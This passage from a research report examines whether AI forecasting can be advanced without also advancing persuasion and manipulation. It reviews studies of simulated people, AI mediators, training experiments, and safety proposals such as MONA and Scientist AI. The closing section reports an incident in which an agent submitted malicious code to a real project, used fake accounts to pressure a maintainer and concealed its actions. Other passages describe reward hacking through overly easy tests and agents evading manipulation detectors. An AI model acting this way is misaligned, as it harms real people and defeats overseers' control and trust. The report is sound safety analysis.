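The participants also played economic games with real payments, including a version of the trust game, and adding interviews and surveys to the simulations did not improve predictions of their choices. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only the basic facts about each person. Both versions predicted more rational choices than people made, the same bias that models showed when they predicted people's choices between gambles. Dezfouli and colleagues avoided this problem by training their predictor on people's actual choices, including their mistakes.

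Simulations of individuals also do badly on questions unlike those they were built from. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used people's answers to more than 500 questions to make a simulated "twin" of each person. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question averaged only 0.20. The twins' answers were no closer to people's real answers than those of simulations given only basic personal facts, although the twins predicted somewhat better who would give higher or lower answers than other people.

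A simulation of a person can look accurate without capturing anything particular to them if it stays close to what most people say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predicted personality from people's writing, the predictions with low average error often barely differed from the typical person's answers. A company could honestly advertise such a digital twin as accurate even though a buyer would learn very little about the individual from it.

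Average predictions can also be inaccurate. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, making it about as informative as a survey of ten people. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A politician who relied on them might think the public was more divided than it is. Predicting which of two messages will work better can be easier than measuring opinion, because an error that affects both predictions equally cancels out.

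Centaur is a language model intended to predict human behavior in general. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In all but one of the experiments they compared, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models did. Anyone can download Centaur, so for many laboratory tasks, somebody repeating the method of Dezfouli and colleagues could start with it instead of collecting data and training a predictor.

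But Centaur may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some of its tasks with an order to choose a particular option, Centaur often kept giving the answers that suited the original task. This weakness matters especially for steering, because a program searching for ways to push people is likely to try situations that the predictor never saw in training. Dezfouli and colleagues warned about the same problem, which may partly explain why their program did better against the simulated players (76.4%) than against real ones (70%), though the two groups of people also differed.

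### Predicting what a group can agree on

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind researchers that was tested with 5,734 people in Britain. The mediator also predicts how people will respond to a message and chooses the message accordingly, but its purpose is to find a statement that people who disagree can all support.

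Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members write criticisms of it, the system uses them to produce and rank new drafts, and the group makes a final choice.

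The Habermas Machine's method is close to what a propagandist would do with a collection of posts. Both would predict how people will react to candidate messages and use a rule to choose among them. The Habermas Machine predicts each person's reaction separately, but it uses opinions that people wrote for this purpose, and it favors statements that win support across the group.

Tessler and colleagues compared their AI mediator with human mediators by choosing one member of each group at random to write statements for the others. The members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. This lead is modest, especially since the human mediators were ordinary participants and a professional might have done better. The AI's main advantage may be that it can serve thousands of groups at once.

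People often changed their views during the process. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the groups became less divided. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The revised statements gave considerable weight to the minority's objections.

A group can agree on something false, so more agreement isn't always an improvement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system does not check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. A model that predicts endorsement will score a false statement as highly as a true one if people like both equally. This may not matter much for a question about values, such as the voting age. If the group were discussing vaccine safety, somebody would have to supply the evidence separately.

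### Practicing with a simulated leader

Models that predict people's behavior can also help officials prepare to deal with others. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk with virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. In the sanctions case, the foreign minister could use such a tool to test how the neighbor's leader might respond to different ways of announcing a tariff, while still making the decision herself.

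The evidence on simulated people is a reason not to treat a simulated leader's answers as forecasts. Park and colleagues had each person's candid two-hour account of their own life. An analyst usually has only a leader's speeches, other people's memoirs and intelligence reports, and the leader has reasons to hide what he thinks. A fluent imitation of the leader could make the analyst overconfident.

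A simulation doesn't have to copy a person exactly to be useful. Students who role-played in Green's studies forecast conflicts fairly well without knowing the individuals involved, probably because they had to respond to someone who opposed them. A minister who practices with a chatbot can get that kind of opposition at any hour and restart the conversation after a mistake.

The best evidence that such practice helps comes from everyday conflict rather than diplomacy. In *Rehearsal* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues built a system that plays the other person in a dispute, such as an argument at work. It also suggests other ways the user could have replied and shows where each might have led. They gave 40 people either practice with the system or a lecture on the same theory of conflict, then put each in a live dispute with a person working for the experimenters. Those who had practiced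 used 67% fewer aggressive, competitive tactics than the lecture group and twice as many cooperative ones.

The study was small and measured what people did soon after training. But the participants faced the live dispute without AI help, so they had learned something they could use on their own. A minister who had an AI system write her replies would not get this benefit. The skill could also help someone outmaneuver an opponent, since people can practice bluffing as easily as apologizing.

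### The objective, who sets it and who agrees to it

The two trustees are the clearest evidence that the objective matters, because they shared a predictor, a training method and a game. A developer who had released only the predictor could not have controlled which trustee somebody built with it.

A system built to help a group can be used to steer it if someone outside the group can change the system's objective. Suppose a government runs a mediator like the Habermas Machine, and three drafts have predicted support of 74%, 71% and 66%. The government prefers the last one, so it tells the system to choose the draft closest to its own policy among those with at least 60% predicted support. The group would receive a statement that most members could accept, and would probably believe that the statement reflected its own common ground. To protect themselves, the members would need to see the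 selection rule and the rejected drafts, or have a mediator chosen by someone they all trusted.

People's knowledge and consent matter most when a system tries to influence the same people it models. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments supplied their own opinions, saw the statements and could criticize them. Participants in the experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues had signed a consent form and could lose only a little money. But the steering in the choice game relied on hiding half of the rewards from them, so it would probably have been weaker if they had known about it. People who read a post that someone chose for its power to discourage vaccination have not consented to anything.

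Analysts who talk to an AI imitation of a foreign leader do so without his consent, and he would probably object. The lack of consent does not make the practice harmful, since governments have always tried to anticipate each other and a better understanding might prevent a war. It becomes manipulation if the analysts use the imitation to find the lie he is most likely to believe. Nothing in the simulation prevents this, and a transcript of the practice sessions would be better evidence of the analysts' intent than any measure of the model's accuracy.

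A company that runs such a system on its own computers can keep those transcripts and refuse certain requests, but it can do neither when the predictor runs on the user's machine. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that fits on a laptop. On opinion surveys from the same families as its training data, it matched the real spread of answers about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did, with around 6% of answers in the wrong place for both. On new questions it did worse than Opus, at 4.7% against 3.3%, but that might be good enough for someone who wants to compare messages in private.

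## Whether the abilities can be advanced separately: correlation, training and removal studies

A developer who wants an AI system to forecast better without manipulating better needs to know what else improves when forecasting does. Comparisons of people and of AI models show that good forecasters tend to be good at other things too. Training experiments suggest the abilities are easier to separate than those comparisons imply, but they haven't tested whether a model trained to forecast becomes more persuasive, which is the most important question. Removing an ability from a finished model has proved harder than avoiding adding it in the first place.

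### People who forecast well and read others well

In some markets, insiders know more than other traders about what an asset will be worth. The other traders have to work out what the insiders know from orders and prices alone. Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) found in *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”* that people who were better at predicting price changes in such markets also scored higher on two tests of theory of mind.

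*What Makes a Good Trader?* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, 2018) used laboratory markets to identify three sources of trading success. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, helps traders with the statistics. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, helps them avoid biases. Theory of mind helps them judge how much information an order contains.

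These markets are a special case because the price people were predicting resulted from what other traders knew and wanted. The results support the view that forecasting some human affairs draws on an understanding of people. They do not suggest that someone who is good at forecasting natural events, such as frost, is likely to be good at reading faces.

A second line of research looks at forecasters who predict other forecasters. It normally takes months to find out who is accurate, since the events have to happen first. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) found that one way to identify good forecasters sooner is to ask people what they expect others to believe. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, methods of this kind work almost as well as scoring forecasts against what happened. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) propose that people could use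 the same cue in everyday life by trusting those who predict others' predictions well.

A person can do well on such a test without thinking about anyone else, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that forecasting and theory of mind go together. Suppose the evidence on a question points to about 30%, and most forecasters answer close to that. If two people each assume that everyone agrees with them, the one who estimates 32% will be about two points off in predicting the others' answers, and the one who estimates 70% will be about 40 points off. The first predicts the others better only because she is better at forecasting the event. A fairer test of theory of mind would use questions on which the crowd is wrong, so that a good forecaster would have to set her own answer aside to predict theirs.

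General intelligence may also explain part of the link. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and found that intelligence, measured beforehand, consistently predicted accuracy. If intelligence also helps people on theory-of-mind tests, the two abilities would be correlated even if neither contributed to the other.

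### Models that are good at most things

Language models show the same pattern more strongly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the forecasting test of that name, compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. The correlation was −0.68. Lower Brier scores are better, so the models people preferred also tended to forecast better. On average, a model rated 100 points higher had a Brier score about 0.03 lower. Brier scores correlated almost as strongly with the computing power used in training (−0.67).

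Newer models fit this pattern too. In an early version of ForecastBench-Sim, the test built on simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ForecastBench results and general capability across 23 models. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one scale. In the November 2026 version, which added a city simulator and an epidemic model alongside the strategy game Freeciv, they found a correlation of 0.86 between the index and the overall results of 24 models.

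Given a correlation that high, forecasting tests may measure nothing except general capability. Model rankings on ForecastBench-Sim had correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with those on two forecasting tests that use real events, but only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench. After Lee and colleagues controlled for general capability, the three correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and the margin of error for each included zero. Models may well have a forecasting skill separate from general capability, but these comparisons included too few models to show it.

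The Freeciv results are weak evidence that predicting rivals is a separate ability. On Freeciv questions whose true probability was between 5% and 95%, the correlation between accuracy and general capability was only 0.18, compared with 0.80 for similar questions about the simulated cities. Freeciv has five rival civilizations, while the city simulator has no players. However, all 24 models did worse on the Freeciv questions than a simple rule that used the frequencies from other games, and all of them gave probabilities that were too low on average. The more capable models were still better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with a correlation of 0.72. Freeciv's rivals also follow fixed rules, so they are a poor test of whether a model understands an opponent that thinks.

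Factor analysis studies such patterns more systematically, by looking for a small number of underlying differences that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor across 591 language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fit better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The result depends on which models and tests are included. If the models range from tiny to enormous, a general factor is almost guaranteed, because the largest are better at nearly everything. Neither analysis was designed to test forecasting or persuasion, so neither could show whether these abilities form separate factors.

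### What a shared factor leaves open

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how training changes a single model. Good long jumpers also tend to be good sprinters, but practicing the takeoff will not make anyone run faster.

Suppose a model's forecasting score is *g* + *f* and its theory-of-mind score is *g* + *t*, where *g* is general capability and *f* and *t* are skills specific to each test, uncorrelated with *g* and with each other. If *g* has a variance of 3 across models and *f* and *t* each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Now suppose a developer trains one model on forecasting questions. If the training raises *f* by one point, only the forecasting score rises by one, but if it raises *g* by one point, both scores do. The correlation of 0.75 is compatible with either result, so distinguishing them requires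 an experiment that trains one ability and then measures the other.

The correlation does matter when a developer improves forecasting simply by switching to a larger or newer general model. The switch raises *g*, which also improves the model's understanding of people, as the rapid progress on false-belief tests showed. Much of the recent progress in AI forecasting has come from better general models.

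Other methods improve forecasting without changing the models themselves, such as combining several models, as Cassi AI does, or giving them better access to data. These methods teach the models nothing new about people, so they add little to theory of mind. They are the easiest way to advance one ability alone, though a propagandist can also connect a model to a search engine.

### Training a model on events that have already happened

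Reinforcement learning trains a model by making answers that earn a higher reward more likely. In forecasting, the event's outcome can determine the reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news headlines from before a chosen date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. It saw the questions in date order and each only once, because repeating them would have taught it the answers.

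They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After 10,000 market questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| With 100,000 generated questions added and seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
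| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the market. In a simulation where each model bought or sold one share on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, although both were less accurate than the market prices. In a real market, that profit would have come at someone else's expense, as with the speculator's frost forecast.

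For this to work, the reward must penalize very poor forecasts much more than slightly poor ones. A common training algorithm rescales the rewards within each question, which makes the two penalties nearly equal. A model that Turtel and colleagues trained this way became badly overconfident. For example, it gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. When they removed the rescaling, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% to 7.9%.

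The Trump question also shows that the training covered more than impersonal events. A model would do better on it by learning how Trump talks. If enough of the questions are like this, rewarding accuracy alone will teach a model something about individuals.

Later work extended the method to larger models and to questions without a fixed list of answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of a model with 32 billion parameters by 27% and halved its calibration error. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 training questions. The model being trained answered each one with its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The same process, applied to later news, produced a question about who would be confirmed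 as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025.

Chandak and colleagues found that a Brier reward alone made the model answer "Unknown" too readily, about 40% of the time. In their version of the score, where higher is better, a correct guess with stated probability *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². A guess with a true 5% chance of being right therefore averages at most 0.0025 points, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. Adding one point for every correct guess raised that average to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the extra point does not depend on *q*, the model still scored highest on average when it stated the probability it actually assigned to its guess.

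The resulting model has 8 billion parameters, and on 302 questions from May to August 2025 it had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has tested such a news-trained model with real money or against expert forecasters.

### How far the training carries over

After training on news questions, Chandak and colleagues' model was also better calibrated on tests of obscure facts, graduate-level science and general knowledge, none of which involve the future. It had apparently learned something general about how confident to be. This is welcome because a well-calibrated system can warn its user when it might be wrong.

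Forecasting skill itself transferred less between question formats. In a separate comparison, they trained copies of a model on 20,000 examples each. Training on yes-or-no questions from a prediction market barely improved the model's score on open-ended news questions, which rose from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions raised that score to 0.086 but did not help with yes-or-no questions. If practice with one forecasting format helps so little with another, it seems unlikely to help much with something as different as persuading a stranger.

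Even related habits of reasoning improved unevenly. A consistent forecaster gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, and never rates two events together as more likely than either one alone. After training, the model's errors on pairs of events shrank by 75% on one measure, but its errors on opposites grew by 46%. Overall inconsistency fell by 15% on that measure and by 4% on another, according to the detailed results in the appendix, but the main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%.

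What a forecaster learns about people depends on the questions it is trained on. Names of people made up about 45% of the answers in this training set, and places another 20%. Answering such questions requires a model to know a lot about who holds power, and sometimes what those people want. The model does not have to find out what a particular person believes by talking to them, which o3 failed to do with the MindGames bot, and it isn't rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

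Training on past events has another safety advantage. A model can't influence an event that is already over, so the reward can't teach it to bring about what it predicts. Newer systems lose some of this protection. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on questions that are still open, lets it search the web for evidence, and rewards it once the outcome is known. Unlike earlier training, this teaches the model to look for information as well as interpret it. But if people read the forecasts while the questions are open, training could reward a forecast for influencing the event. A developer can avoid this by keeping the training forecasts hidden until the event is over, as in a counterfactual oracle.

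### Training on competitive games

Training on games against an opponent seems to improve a wider range of other abilities. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves, with a reward only for winning. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained none of these subjects.

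Liu and colleagues found habits in the model's written reasoning that are useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time. Late in training, the model calculated the average payoff of its options in 78% of games and used the same kind of calculation in 28% of its mathematical solutions. Forecasters use this kind of calculation too, so training on games might improve forecasting, though this experiment did not test forecasting.

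It did include games that the model had never practiced. In one of them, Truth and Deception, a player tries to persuade the other to choose the false one of two statements. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with results for Pig Dice, a game without deception in which a player decides when to stop rolling.

| Version of the model | Truth and Deception | Pig Dice |
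|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| Trained on poker | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Trained on all three | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Standard version trained to follow instructions | 75.5% | 97.6% |

Training on nothing but tic-tac-toe raised a model's win rate at a game of deception from 49.6% to 79.9%, but most of that gain probably came from learning to take part competently. The same training raised its win rate at Pig Dice from almost nothing to nearly 100%, which suggests that the untrained model could hardly play a game by the rules. The standard version, which had learned to follow instructions, already won 75.5% of the deception games, and training on games added between 4 and 9 percentage points beyond that. When three models, each trained on a different game, played Truth and Deception against each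 other, the one trained on negotiation won 55.8% of its games, the one trained on tic-tac-toe 48.7% and the one trained on poker 45.4%. Negotiation practice seems to have taught the model a little about misleading people that the other games did not.

The spillover to mathematics was also much smaller, only 1.4 points, in a model that could already reason well after extensive training on mathematics. The large gains in weaker models may therefore come from drawing out a general ability to think before answering, which almost any well-designed training can do.

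A model that trained against one fixed opponent, a small version of Gemini, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than that of models trained against themselves. It had apparently learned to exploit that opponent's mistakes, which is of little use elsewhere. Self-play prevents this because the model also learns to stop making the mistakes it learns to exploit.

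### Training on questions about minds

Training models directly on theory of mind greatly improves their test scores but helps much less beyond the tests. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised scores by about 40% on a test with questions about what one character thinks another character thinks. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 84.5%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. The training included up to three levels of such beliefs, and the models also did well on questions with four. Their performance in mathematics did not change.

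In the same study, a model with only half a billion parameters went from 23.8% to 85.8% on the four-level questions, which people find very hard. This is a reason for doubt, because so small a model is unlikely to have acquired a deeper understanding of people than most people have. It more likely found a procedure for this type of story, such as keeping a list of who was in the room when an object moved.

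*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on seven different combinations of theory-of-mind tasks and testing it on held-out tasks, including one complete benchmark. The skill did not carry over to the held-out tasks. Larger models might behave differently, but these results are evidence against the idea that theory of mind is a single ability that training can raise or lower.

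These results are also evidence against the fear that training a model to forecast will improve its reasoning about beliefs as a side effect. If training a small model directly on questions about beliefs does not reliably improve its answers to other questions about beliefs, training it on forecasting questions that only touch on beliefs is unlikely to do so.

### The experiment that would settle it

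These forecasting studies measured accuracy, calibration, consistency and profit. None reports whether its model became more persuasive or more deceptive. An experiment to test this would not be hard to design, and most of what it needs already exists.

A researcher would train four copies of one model with the same amount of computing power. One would forecast human decisions, such as votes, strikes and appointments, and another would forecast storms, harvests and river levels. A third would solve mathematics problems, and the last would negotiate against itself. The mathematics copy is a control, because reinforcement learning of almost any kind can make a model reason better, and a gain that it shares with the forecasters cannot be attributed to forecasting practice.

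All four copies would then take the same tests. New forecasting questions would show whether the training had worked. SimpleToM would show whether the copies had become better at predicting behavior from beliefs, and MindGames would show whether they could find out what a target wanted and choose facts accordingly. Finally, each copy would try to change real people's opinions, once with instructions to be honest and once without. The last test would be the most expensive. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two copies would require about 6,300 conversations with each.

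The comparison between the first two copies would be the most useful for policy. If both forecast better but only the one trained on human decisions became more persuasive than the mathematics copy, developers could concentrate on forecasting the weather, crops and disease, and treat political forecasting with more care. If neither became more persuasive, the case for advancing all kinds of forecasting would be much stronger. If both did, the spillover would come from forecasting in general, and developers could do little to advance forecasting without also advancing persuasion. A developer could run this experiment on an open model in a few months, which is little work given how much policy depends on the result.

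### Disturbing the parameters tied to theory of mind

A developer could also try to remove theory of mind from a finished model. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each parameter affected a model's answers on false-belief tests. They selected the most influential parameters, excluding those that were also important for ordinary text, and replaced them with an average value. Replacing as few as one in 100,000 of the model's parameters this way made it worse at theory-of-mind tests, while changing parameters at random did not.

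| Model | Theory-of-mind score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.9 → 47.9 | 7.2 → 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.8 → 7.7 |

The first three models lost between 21% and 35% of their score. They also became worse at repeating a passage of text word for word, and most of the models did worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

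Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how these models track each word's position in a text. Disturbing the parameters interferes with this tracking, so the model pays attention to the wrong words. A model that loses track of word order will have trouble with a story about who moved the marble and who saw it, and with many other tasks. Jamba handles word order differently, and the researchers could not find any small set of its parameters whose disturbance did much harm to theory of mind.

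The detailed scores support the same conclusion. After the disturbance, one version of Llama scored 96% on stories about a mislabeled bag, up from 87.5%. Its scores fell on the control stories, in which the character has no false belief because she opens the bag or somebody tells her what is in it. The model still attributed false beliefs to people, but it missed the details that show whether a belief is false.

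The drop is also somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers tried many settings for each model and reported the one that did the most damage. The experiment is better evidence about how language models read than about a part of the model that understands people, and the same intervention would also make it harder for a model to read the news when forecasting.

### Leaving people out of the training data

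Never teaching a model something may be easier than removing it later, and this works for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests, and even further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text largely failed to teach them the missing knowledge. But the models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

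Knowledge of people is much harder to filter than details about a dangerous virus, which appear in a small number of specialized documents. Beliefs, desires and lies appear in nearly every novel, court judgment and news report. A forecaster needs the news reports, and it can't understand one about a union leader's threat to strike without some idea of why people make threats.

Evan Hubinger proposed a more drastic version, which he called "STEM AI", in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). He described training a system only on mathematics, science and engineering, and using tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it is not modeling anything else. Such a system could be very good at designing a battery while having almost no model of the people who will buy it. Hubinger, much like Kumar and Garrabrant, aimed to avoid the dangers of systems that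 model people.

Training a system only on physics and biology would separate some of the abilities quite cleanly. The system could forecast storms, harvests and perhaps the early spread of a disease, but not an election or the response to a tariff. Users would have to put questions to it in a technical form, because it would have learned little from ordinary language. These limits would make it almost useless to a finance ministry. They also give companies little reason to build one, since commercial demand is mostly for systems that understand what people ask for.

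### Whether a general reasoner would relearn what was missing

The strongest objection to both filtering and removal is that a sufficiently capable system could teach itself the missing skill. Suppose a developer builds an agent with a separate component for understanding people, then switches that component off. The agent still needs a general ability to learn, or it could not deal with anything new. If its task is to earn money, and influencing customers earns money, it has a reason to learn what makes them buy. It can do so by trial and error, as it would learn to repair an unfamiliar machine.

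Some evidence fits this. A single reminder more than doubled the small Llama model's accuracy at predicting behavior, and O'Brien's filtered models could use dangerous knowledge once it was in the prompt. In both cases, what the model lacked was small compared with what it could already do. An agent with internet access could find many books on psychology and negotiation.

Besides intelligence, a system needs several things to relearn how to model opponents after that ability has been removed: information about people, chances to practice on them, a way to retain what it learns, and a task that rewards the effort. An agent that negotiates with the same suppliers for a year has all of these, while a forecaster that reads a question, returns a probability and keeps no memory of the exchange has hardly any. Removal therefore works best in systems that were not very dangerous to begin with. It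 protects least in long-running agents, where a developer would want it most, though it might still delay relearning long enough for somebody to notice that an agent has started to study its customers' fears.

Another response is to accept that a capable system will understand people and to focus on what it is rewarded for. A developer might train an agent to drop any line of thought that a detector flags as planning to manipulate someone. The agent would still be able to model people, so the method's success depends on how often the detector is wrong and whether the agent learns to evade the detector instead of giving up manipulation.

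### Limiting how far ahead a system is rewarded

Long-horizon planning may be easier to hold back than theory of mind, because developers choose how far ahead outcomes count toward a reward. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one way to limit such planning in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later success makes every step that led to it more likely, including steps that nobody would have approved of. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends on its immediate result and on how promising an overseer thinks it is, but not on what happens later.

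In one MONA experiment, a model first wrote tests for software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training rewarded the model if the software passed, and it learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA rewarded the test-writing step only for the overseer's opinion of the tests, not for the later pass, and the model did not learn to make them too easy. The overseer still looks ahead, so the system can follow a sensible long-term plan, but it has no incentive to follow one whose purpose the overseer can't see. It will therefore also miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

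In the sanctions case, a negotiating agent trained this way would get no reward for a misleading remark in March that helped it in September, unless the overseer had approved of the remark at the time. If the overseer approved of misleading the neighbor, the agent would learn to do it. MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation that works within a single step, such as a frightening message that gets an immediate signature.

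Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes a way to train long-range forecasting in models that pursue only rewards received soon after answering, even though the outcome of a ten-year question comes far too late to provide such a reward. At each step, the model predicts what it will say about the event at the next step, and that later answer determines its reward. Only the last forecast is scored against what happened. For a question about sanctions within six months, January's forecast would be scored against February's, February's against March's, and so on until June's, which would be scored against the event. If the model forecasts honestly in June, it scores best in May by honestly predicting that forecast, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to January.

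The chain depends on the model staying short-sighted. A model that aimed for the highest total score could answer 50% every month until the end. Its predictions of itself would be perfect for most of the chain, and it would lose points only on the last links. This is the bank-run problem again, with the model's later answers replacing the customers' behavior. But if the method works, it separates two abilities that often appear together, because a system could forecast events ten years away without having a reason to plan that far ahead.

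### A system that explains and does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to build the separation into the design. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would express uncertainty, so if two theories fit the data equally well but lead to different predictions, the answer should reflect the difference. The system would be designed to explain what people say and do, rather than to imitate or please them, and it would have no goals in the world. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

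One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to guard other AI systems. Before an agent takes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action leads to serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that probability was too high. The guard is a conditional forecaster, and it must be accurate because it would often be judging an agent that is cleverly trying to get a harmful action approved. It would also have to understand people, since it could not recognize a manipulative message without some idea of how the reader would react.

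The design therefore keeps forecasting and theory of mind together and separates both from the ability to act. This avoids the relearning objection because neither ability has been left out. Another objection is that a goal, a search procedure and the power to act are easy to add to a good predictor. A careful developer could keep the system on its own computers and refuse some questions, though harmful and protective questions can look the same, as with requests to rank posts about vaccines.

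## Deployed systems and official risk lists

In 2026, several AI agents had more power to act than their testers had accounted for, and used it against real people and companies. These incidents are the most direct evidence of which abilities agents use when they act in ways their developers didn't intend. Official lists of dangerous abilities mostly record what experts and companies expect to go wrong. The lists differ on persuasion and rarely mention theory of mind.

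### An attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers let the agents use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

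In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, made several fake accounts and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When the submission was publicly challenged, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

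The agent relied mainly on planning. It pursued one goal over many steps and tried another route whenever one failed. It did not visibly forecast world events. It needed some general knowledge of how people think, since it expected a reviewer to give way to what looked like several independent users, but this was not enough to fool the maintainer. The attack might have succeeded if the agent had understood that particular person better, though it would probably have tried even with a poorer understanding.

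The agent had not been told whether deception was allowed, and nobody had asked for it. UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in runs where they had what they needed.

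### Knowing that the target was real

Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. A long-running agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and they added up to 16 statements to this summary saying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real.

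Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even when its summary included all 16 statements. But when the researchers stopped and questioned it, about four statements were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

Five of the six other models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, however. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

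The small Llama model also failed to apply what it could state about other people, but a reminder helped. Mythos 5 seems to have had enough information and continued anyway, so being better at modeling people would probably not have made it safer.

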